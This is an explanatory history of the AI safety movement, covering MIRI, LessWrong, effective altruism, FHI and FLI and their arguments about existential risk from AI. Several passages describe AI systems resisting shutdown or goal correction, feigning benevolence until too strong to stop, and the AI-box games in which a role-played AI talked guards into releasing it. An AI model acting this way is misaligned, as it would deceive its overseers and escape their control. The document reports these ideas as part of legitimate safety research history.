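# The AI Safety Camp: Its Research Lineages and Institutions

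## What is meant by the AI safety camp

The AI safety camp is the set of people and institutions that journalists, politicians and researchers usually group under the name "AI safety", whether or not those people accept it. Mathematicians at small nonprofits belong to it, and so do philosophers who study human extinction, university computer scientists, research teams inside the companies that build the largest models, policy researchers, and officials who test models for governments. (A training programme also has the name AI Safety Camp; it is one small part of this much larger set.)

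"AI safety" is also the name of an aim, preventing harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a project as AI safety research if, and only if, its purpose is to prevent or reduce the harm that comes from building and using AI. This definition covers both a study of whether hiring software ranks women below men and a proof about how a machine far cleverer than any human would behave. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers in the field would agree to the definition if asked, but often don't use the term that way. In practice, people treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal and reserve the name for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, an introduction for newcomers, also warns that the natural reading of "AI safety" is preventing accidents with AI, but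 that many researchers mean something narrower without saying so.

In ordinary usage, the term also has a social sense, referring to a group of people. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2023 and 2024, asked seventeen experts what big mistakes "the AI safety community" had made. One answer was that it was too insular, a criticism that fits a group but not an aim. Everyone approached for an interview already gave some credit to the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence, which suggests that the community was not understood to include people working on problems such as hiring software.

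Many people work to prevent harm from AI without ever having had anything to do with the AI safety camp. People can also be well inside the camp, for example as recruiters or event organisers, without doing any research on harm. The distinction between the aim and the group matters because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the boundary of a field affects what its members read, whom they work with, and whom politicians treat as experts.

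### Six terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count even if it killed no one, while a war that killed a billion people might not if civilisation later recovered.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, such as one person, an institution or all of humanity. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger distinguishes two demands that are both called alignment. One is that a tool does what its user meant, as when a translation app translates the sentence it is given. The other, which could be much harder, is that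 an agent acting on its own initiative does what its user would approve of.

Effective altruism is a movement, formed around 2010, that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or effort. William MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, describes it as both a research project and a practical project of acting on the results, and deliberately makes no claim about how much people ought to give. AI is one of the movement's several causes. MacAskill credits the movement with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and helping technical AI safety become a mainstream research area in 2016.

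Longtermism, a term that dates from 2017, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority; a stronger version makes it *the* key priority. It often goes together with concern about existential risk, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. But people can worry about extinction without being longtermists, since someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone now alive already has reason enough to act.

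The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias, from 2006, and LessWrong, from 2009. Its declared subject is better reasoning, which *New User's Guide to LessWrong* explains as reasoning that more often leads to true beliefs and good decisions. AI was a concern from the start. According to *History of Less Wrong*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose essays provided LessWrong's initial content, turned to teaching rationality because he wanted to produce people who could do AI safety research.

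AI ethics is the research community that studies bias, unfairness, lack of accountability and other harms of deployed systems. One of its main meetings, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (ACM FAccT), covers software that sorts and scores people in areas such as credit, insurance, parole and immigration. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) associates AI ethics with injustice and tangible harm, and AI safety with anticipating what more capable systems might do. But it finds that both communities are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

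Writers differ on how to separate AI safety from AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) distinguishes the two communities by their approach to alignment, which AI safety researchers treat as a problem of control and AI ethics researchers as a problem of justice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the two names only "for the sake of convenience", and notes that alignment sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two.

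### Four tests of membership

People usually decide whether a researcher is "AI safety" by the aim of the work, the ideas it builds on, who funds it, or how the researcher describes themselves. They often don't say which one they are using.

Aim seems the obvious criterion for defining the camp, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend it, but it can be read broadly or narrowly. The broad definition covers any work against harm from AI, including most of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want this breadth. They argue that people who study social harms and people who study catastrophes should work more closely together, and that both should have a voice when governments discuss AI safety. But the definition is so broad that it hardly describes any existing group. The narrow definition covers only work against extinction or something comparably bad, which Burden and colleagues call "AI existential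 safety". It excludes nearly all of AI ethics and most research on ordinary accidents.

With either version, someone has to judge what a piece of work is for, and that is often unclear. A method that makes an image classifier harder to fool could serve a carmaker, an army or a person worried about extinction. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) admits in *How we define AI safety tools* that AI safety research has no objective definition, so ETO's counts of papers in the field are bound to be imprecise.

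Some people define the camp by intellectual descent, meaning where a person's ideas come from. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the roots of AI safety to the writing of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on existential risk. Burden and colleagues go back further, to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". People who use this test tend to group together what others consider separate traditions. For instance, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat several overlapping groups as a single community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

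But how closely AI safety and AI ethics are related depends on how far back one looks. *Studying People to Study AI* also traces both to the ethics of technology, the sociology of science and technology, and safety engineering, which studies how complex systems fail. One can also learn little about either field today from its origins, since an engineer can use a method every day without knowing who invented it or what they feared.

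Other people identify the camp's members by who funds them. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) mentions research centres and philanthropies dedicated to long-term existential risk, along with leading figures in the AI industry, among those who have taken an interest in AI safety. The advantage of this test is that grants, unlike motives, leave records. Its weakness is that a grant is evidence of the donor's aims, while the recipient may have had other aims or only needed the money. The test also works badly for employees of companies and governments, whose money comes from customers, investors or taxpayers with no view on AI safety.

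What people call themselves is good evidence of how they want to be seen in a given year, but weaker evidence of what they do. Krueger became a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger recalls that the other research director, Yarin Gal, accepted the title of AI safety researcher but not that of AI *existential* safety researcher. Another researcher told Krueger that they worked on alignment, not the "crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. The names have shifted partly because people have chosen them for tactical reasons since around 2015, when "AI safety" came into wide use, and have dropped them when they became liabilities. Krueger links some of the recent rebranding as "AI security" to attempts by the Trump administration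 and technology interests to discredit "AI safety".

### Three invented researchers

Suppose that a theorist works at a nonprofit and expects AI to cause human extinction unless somebody solves certain mathematical problems first. She studies whether one can design a machine that neither stops people from switching it off nor manipulates them into doing so. Because she also came to this problem through LessWrong, receives her salary from a foundation with effective altruist sympathies, and calls herself an AI safety researcher, she passes every test for belonging to the camp.

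Suppose a robotics professor wants delivery robots to recognise wheelchair users in heavy rain. His work passes the broad version of the aim test because a robot that fails to recognise them may injure somebody, but it fails the narrow version because it has nothing to do with extinction. His ideas come from computer vision and control engineering, and he has heard of Bostrom but never read him. A national science agency and a carmaker fund his laboratory. Yet the sign on its door reads "Safe AI", and he would object to being told that he does not work on AI safety.

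The civil servant is harder to classify. She tests whether new models would help an amateur make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network. This work easily passes the broad version of the aim test. Whether it passes the narrow version depends on which threat she is testing for. A chemical attack would be a catastrophe but nowhere near extinction, while her office also checks whether models try to escape human control, which is what the theorist fears. Her descent is mixed too, because she trained as a chemist in a defence ministry and learned her testing methods from colleagues who came from AI safety nonprofits. Taxpayers fund her work, and she describes it as national security.

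| | Aim (broad) | Aim (narrow) | Descent | Funds | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | In | In | In | In | In |
| Robotics professor | In | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Civil servant | In | Unclear | Partly in | Out | Out |

Small changes in circumstance can change whether someone counts as part of the camp. If the professor accepts a grant from a foundation focused on extinction risk, he passes the funds test, even though his work hasn't changed. If the civil servant's ministry puts "AI safety" back on her business card, she passes the self-description test.

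Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the professor and still disagree about whether he belongs to the camp. Much of the public argument over the camp seems to be of this kind. Critics who describe a small network with shared funders and a shared creed are defining the camp by descent and money, and the theorist may well fit their description. Defenders who describe an ordinary branch of engineering are defining it by its broad aim, and may be equally right about the professor.

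### The lineages in order of appearance

The oldest lineage began in 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, the rationalist blogs followed in 2006 and 2009, and effective altruism got its name in December 2011. Mathematical work on idealised reasoning agents and policy research on advanced AI both took shape from about 2013. Machine learning researchers began studying accidents in learned systems in 2014, AI companies set up alignment teams from 2015, and university alignment groups appeared from 2016. AI ethics grew alongside this work, mostly separately, and ACM FAccT first met in New York in February 2018. Grants and training programmes expanded quickly from 2021, and organisations specialising in testing models for dangerous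 abilities emerged from 2022. In 2023 the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes, and campaigners began publicly demanding that companies stop building more powerful systems.

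## The Singularity Institute and the rationalist community, 2000 to 2012

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). He was twenty and had attended neither high school nor college. The founders wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's later account of its strategy, they expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality, which would have left little reason to fear such a machine or to delay building it.

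Yudkowsky gave up the assumption once he began to work out what would make such a machine benevolent. MIRI dates its change of course to around 2003, but the change was probably more gradual. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 was already to create a "Friendly" AI, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, warned that failure could do arbitrarily great damage. The institute now believed that somebody had to make the machine safe first, but in 2012 it still hoped to build one itself.

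### The core argument

The institute replaced its early optimism with an argument that is still the best-known case for AI as an existential risk. Its premises are that machines that can improve themselves may quickly become far more intelligent than people, that intelligence does not by itself supply good goals, and that a machine pursuing almost any goal would do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. If all of this is right, the first such machine will probably be a disaster unless its makers have given it the right goals beforehand.

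The idea of runaway improvement is much older than the institute. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, notes that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, concerned a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People often omit the rest of the sentence, which Gizmodo reprints and which requires that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good also held that human survival depended on building the machine early, which is closer to the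 institute's founding aim than to its later one.

Whether the process runs away depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose a machine needs a year to redesign itself, and each redesign doubles its working speed. If every redesign is equally hard, the next takes six months and the one after that three, and within two years the machine reaches whatever limit physics sets. If each redesign is twice as hard as the last, every one takes a year. If each is four times as hard as the last, each takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows.

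Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that the rate is hard to estimate but expected it to be high. They thought AI was limited by software rather than chip speed, so once the software existed there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed. They also saw nothing special about the human level of intelligence, since humans are merely the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could. Their hardware argument fits later history badly, because progress in AI has depended heavily on more computing power.

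The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about the pace of AI progress in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, which the institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected advances to come from many competing projects that bought and copied one another's ideas, as in the rest of the economy, so that no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought one project might pull far ahead of the rest. The disagreement matters because a world of many roughly equal AIs would leave people time to notice and correct mistakes.

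The next step in the argument is that a machine could improve quickly without becoming kinder. Yudkowsky (2008) made this case in a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky (2006) had opened a draft by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. They imagine a mind like their own, although human minds are a tiny sample of the minds that could exist. In the chapter's deliberately silly example, somebody reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The missing premise is that the machine would want to bake them. Yudkowsky found the same gap in the claims that a powerful AI will cure all diseases and that it will kill everyone.

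In 2012 Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Kantian philosophers may object that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, in which case the founders' original hope was not foolish. But they would still have to explain how a moral truth could influence a program that searches for plans scoring well by some other standard. The thesis is only that a very intelligent machine with bad goals is possible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

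Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, supplied the remaining step in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". A chess-playing machine cannot win games if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. More computing power and energy would also help it win. Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the general pattern, in which agents with very different final goals tend to share subgoals such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the last of these with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that made him want to. For the same reason, a machine with bad goals would resist having them corrected.

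On this account, the danger comes from a machine's indifference to people, because it might have other uses for the energy, land and materials they need. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that a machine with bad goals might imitate benevolence until it was too strong to stop, so good behaviour during testing would prove little. *Creating Friendly AI* describes an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns the solar system into hardware, exterminating humanity in the process.

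Yudkowsky tested an obvious safeguard, which is to confine the AI so that it can only exchange text with a human guard. He played the AI, and volunteers played the guard. In all three games that Timelines records, in 2002 and 2005, the guard let him out. Three games between acquaintances are weak evidence about real security, but they did show that a guard's confidence beforehand is a poor predictor of whether the guard will keep the AI confined.

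### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however powerful it becomes. In 2001 he ruled out any solution that relied on keeping the machine ignorant or limited, because it would fail once the machine outgrew those limits. He capitalized "Friendly" to mark a technical aim. A Friendly AI does not need to feel anything like human friendship, as long as it acts in ways a person would roughly call friendly.

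The institute hoped for something close to a mathematical guarantee about what an AI is trying to do. Nobody can prove that a chess computer will beat a given champion, but someone who inspects its program may be able to show that it is searching for winning moves. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted that kind of assurance to survive a million successive changes that the AI might make to its own code. The machine had to prefer being Friendly, rather than have other preferences held back by an added conscience, so that, like Gandhi, it would protect its own good goals.

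Even a perfect guarantee that a machine will pursue its goal is useless if the goal is wrong. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, where the machine does not do what its makers intended, from philosophical failure, where it does what they intended but they intended the wrong thing. He illustrated technical failure with a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm used evidence from psychology and neuroscience to argue that human values are too complex to simply write down.

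In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition to try to avoid writing down human values directly. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. One reason for this indirect approach is that moral views change. Yudkowsky and colleagues remarked that an AI built with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

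The proposal describes a goal but gives no method for reaching it. Nobody knew how to compute what one person, let alone all of humanity, would want after such improvements, and the wishes of different people might never converge. The machine's makers would also have to decide whose wishes to include and which changes to a person count as improvements. But a machine that tried to find out what people would want on reflection could correct some of its makers' moral errors, which a fixed list of rules could not do.

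The institute considered restrictions on AI research but did not think they would work. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected a treaty to be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give competitors. Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, argued in the discussion under his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that nuclear weapons require rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas AI research seemed to require only a few computers. He added that an inspector could not easily tell a dangerous program from a harmless one. MIRI changed its mind in 2023 and began to campaign for an international halt.

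### A community before a research field

Very few people worked on Friendly AI through most of this period, and the institute spent much of its effort looking for more. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. MIRI says that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning.

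The institute gained money and a larger audience after it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations the following winter and remained an important donor until 2015. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, and repeated the conference every year until 2012. The speakers held a wide range of views. The first Summit included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was optimistic about the coming machines, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who did not share his optimism. Omohundro spoke in 2007. In 2010 the speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

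The blogs reached people whom a conference could not. Hanson started Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily for long stretches. His posts, known as the Sequences, cover probability, errors of judgement, physics, ethics and the nature of minds, and argue that ordinary intuitions about AI fail badly. He used them to start LessWrong and finished the series in April 2009. The institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment, and many participants in its Visiting Fellows programme had first heard of the institute there. Several of the institute's larger donors discovered its work through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010.

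Because the community grew up around blogs, its members got used to publishing serious arguments on a forum, where readers answered within hours and their comments served much of the purpose of peer review. This let ideas spread quickly and made them easy to challenge. It also meant that most people checking an argument already thought the subject was important, and that outsiders often had to search through years of posts to learn the institute's views.

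Another habit was to attach explicit probabilities to uncertain claims. In 2003 Yudkowsky had written a popular introduction to Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In 2009 the institute put up a website, The Uncertain Future, where visitors could combine their own estimates into a forecast of advanced technology. Stating probabilities makes disagreements easier to locate, though a number can look more precise than the reasoning behind it. The practice later spread well beyond the community. Senator Chuck Schumer opened a United States Senate forum in 2023 by asking participants for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI would lead to catastrophe.

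The community also kept some distance from universities. Muehlhauser regarded independence as an advantage, since the institute could pursue ideas that a university department might find too odd, while Bostrom's institute at Oxford supplied academic credibility. The separation was never complete. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed Friendly AI in the 2009 edition of the leading AI textbook. The philosopher David Chalmers urged his colleagues in an article to take an intelligence explosion seriously, then replied to 26 commentaries on it in *The Singularity*.

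### Karnofsky's critique

The charity evaluator GiveWell made the most thorough examination of the institute in these years. GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried enormous risks but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, later debated this with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to the institute. In their exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), Tallinn hoped for practical tools such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly, but Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usefully design them so early. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, joined their first phone call.

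Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He published the essay only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

Karnofsky's first objection was that even a "Friendly" AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched on an all-powerful machine, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had first checked the institute's formal argument for the design. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages, but admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Yudkowsky answered that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something. He also said that he had never thought a proof sufficient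 for safety, only a necessary part of the work, and that most of the difficulty lay in choosing what to prove.

Karnofsky's most discussed objection concerned what he called "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Both a tool and an agent can calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows it to a person, with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, that a tool had no motive to deceive its user, and that people could use a very intelligent tool to work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that the institute had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. Even Omohundro's paper defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries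 to achieve by acting in the world.

Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty lies in showing the plan to the user. Nobody can check a plan with a billion steps the way a driver checks a route on a map, so the program must choose what to tell its user and needs some standard for choosing well. If the standard is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs, the program may favour predictions that come true because it made them. A LessWrong commenter had imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would need much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He added that the tool idea was not obvious enough for omitting it to count as negligence, since many leading AI researchers had proposed other solutions.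 Karnofsky was not persuaded, and answered that ordinary programmers regularly find ways to make complicated software understandable to its users.

Muehlhauser raised a different, commercial problem. Agents are more useful than tools, so even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh might build an agent. His argument has held up better than either side's technical claims. The first widely used language models answered questions and left people to act on the answers, much as Karnofsky had pictured, but companies soon connected the models to other software and used them as agents.

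Karnofsky also thought that the institute's scenario required too many things to go a particular way. He argued that more specialised AI might transform the world before any sudden jump to general intelligence, or make the theory obsolete. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Muehlhauser denied that the case depended on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people wanted, so it was worth having specialists who studied the problem and could change direction as AI changed.

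Much of the essay was about the organisation. Karnofsky saw few impressive endorsements, little effort by the organisation to test its own performance, and no good evidence for its members' apparent belief that they were unusually rational. Its staff spent more time on LessWrong and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 two former employees had stolen $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget. Muehlhauser conceded much of this, agreeing that the organisation had been badly run and that its members, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said the institute had deliberately emphasised building a movement because a serious research team would need several million dollars a year and mathematicians who did not yet care about the problem. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the board's decision recalled that the board had reported the theft even though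 it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so.

Karnofsky thought that reducing existential risk was a promising cause for philanthropy, and suggested that interested donors save their money for better organisations. He continued to debate the subject with the institute's leaders, including in a published conversation (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He later led Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of AI safety work.

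### The sale of the Summit and the new name

By late 2012 the institute had a community and was turning towards research. In November it held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. The Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation that had grown out of the institute, took over the rationality training. In December Singularity University, a California education company, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. The institute also sold the company the "Singularity" name, and on 30 January 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That April, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

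## Existential-risk centres and effective-altruist funding, 2005 to 2020

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, which gave concern about advanced AI a base in a university. The funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who thought humanity faced a "make or break century" and gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that a small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but Bostrom wanted people who would take on questions that had no established method, and he freed them from teaching.

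Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the institute at first had three salaried researchers besides its director and worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI, partly under a European Union grant. It sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. But it also put the forum arguments into a form that academics could cite and dispute. Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom published the orthogonality thesis in a philosophy journal.

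### The value of a small reduction in risk

Bostrom's reason for putting extinction ahead of problems that kill people today is an expected-value argument. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he began with a deliberately cautious estimate of how many people could still live. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, then:

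10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

This leaves out space settlement and minds running on computers. Now suppose that somebody lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in a hundred million:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

In expectation, this is as good as saving a hundred million people, so even a tiny contribution to preventing extinction seems to do more good than almost anything else a donor could fund. Bostrom had already concluded in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by more than ten million years. This puts safety far ahead of speed, the reverse of the Singularity Institute's original plan.

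The argument supports work on whichever risks are largest and easiest to reduce, not on AI specifically. FHI researchers used the fossil record to argue that natural hazards such as asteroids are not among the largest risks, which left human-made ones, including AI.

Critics distrust an argument in which almost any chance, however small, can outweigh a certain good. If the future could hold 10³⁰ lives, cutting the risk by one part in 10²² would be worth a hundred million lives, though nobody could tell whether a donation had achieved that reduction. Bostrom dramatised the problem himself in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), in which a mugger without a weapon talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising a reward so large that it outweighs Pascal's doubts about receiving it.

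Defenders reply that people sensibly act on small probabilities when they vote or fasten a seat belt. Ignoring small probabilities also seems wrong as a general rule, because if a hundred million people could each remove a hundred-millionth of a risk, and each decided that this was too little to bother with, the whole risk would remain. Many people who work on AI risk also think the chance of catastrophe is several per cent or more, and that only their own share in preventing it is tiny. That makes the argument less like the mugger's, but it isn't evidence that any particular project reduces the risk. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, interviewed a donor who still gave mostly to charities fighting tropical diseases, and who said of the large expected values that "they are kind of like magic numbers".

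The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated. One reason is that 10¹⁶ lives take ten million centuries, so the calculation assumes that people who avoid extinction now will keep avoiding it. If the risk stayed at 10% per century, humanity could expect to last about ten centuries, or 10¹⁰ lives, and Bostrom's reduction would be worth about a hundred of them. Oddly, surviving this century is worth less the more dangerous one thinks the future is. The usual reply, which Martin makes, is that this century is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall sharply if humanity gets through it. That may be right, but the case then depends on a forecast about a very distant future.

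Others object that people who never exist lose nothing by not existing. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction is worth about 80 lives. One reply is that a couple who knew any child of theirs would live in agony would have a reason not to conceive, so the interests of merely possible people can matter. Critics can accept this and still deny that the prospect of a happy life gives anyone a similar reason to conceive. Philosophers have not settled the question, but it matters less to anyone who thinks a project could reduce the risk substantially, since a cut of one in ten thousand would save 800,000 present lives in expectation.

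A graduate student in computer science told Taillandier and colleagues that he had long rejected the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Thinking about population ethics, the part of philosophy concerned with the value of future people's lives, changed his mind. A simpler argument may have persuaded others. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, puts survival first because a civilisation that survives can still solve its other problems.

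### *Superintelligence*

In 2009, Bostrom began writing a book about existential risks in general. AI took over FHI's agenda as the chapter on it outgrew the book and a study group at the institute started discussing it. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke and an early draft of Bostrom's text circulated. FHI then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey.

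Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in 2014. Much of it organised existing arguments, including Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's about goals and resources. Bostrom addressed the old dispute about speed by expressing a machine's rate of improvement as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further.

Bostrom also divided the proposed safeguards into those that limit what a machine can do, such as confinement, and those that shape its goals. Like Yudkowsky, he did not expect limits to hold for long. If the first superintelligent machine could overpower every rival, its makers might have only one chance to get its goals right.

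The book became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. But AI researchers still had doubts. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of people at FHI and MIRI had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems.

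FHI responded partly by publishing at AI conferences. "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, describes a robot that earns more reward for fetching boxes from outdoors than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward from outdoor work, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only meant to keep it dry. A machine could learn to avoid being switched off in the same way. Armstrong and Orseau proved that Q-learning, a standard method, avoids this problem because it estimates the value of the best available action rather than the action the robot ended up taking. They also showed how to adapt another method that does have the problem.

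Dissent also came from within FHI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies would have little need for a single machine with goals of its own, because they could get most of the benefits from many specialised AI services. This idea was close to Karnofsky's "tool AI", and Sandberg thinks it anticipated much of what happened after language models arrived.

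### Cambridge and Puerto Rico

In 2012 Cambridge set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped create it and became its first executive director. The two centres studied the same subject and often worked together. CSER's Shahar Avin co-led a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with Miles Brundage. He also led the design of *Intelligence Rising*, a game for exploring how competition over advanced AI might unfold.

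The physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. In these years, FLI contributed to AI research mainly by organising meetings and giving grants. In January 2015 it brought academic and industry researchers together in Puerto Rico to identify research that could make AI more beneficial. Many AI researchers, along with Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, then signed an open letter in which they asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. People worried only about unreliable software could also support this request.

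Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, and the first round of grants distributed about $7 million among 37 projects. FHI researchers received $1.8 million, but most of the projects were outside FHI. Recipients included established computer scientists such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Percy Liang at Stanford. Ough calls Musk's gift the first major funding for AI safety.

Funding mattered because working on AI safety could damage a researcher's career. One computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he avoided this "fringe" topic because he would lose his funding and could support fewer students. With a grant, a researcher could study the reliability of learning systems as an ordinary technical problem without any connection to LessWrong.

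FLI held another meeting in 2017, at Asilomar in California, and published a list of principles for AI development. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of modern machine learning, both signed. Bengio later became one of the best-known scientists warning about extinction, and LeCun one of the best-known critics of such warnings, so a signature from these years is weak evidence of a person's later views on the risk.

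### How effective altruists chose AI

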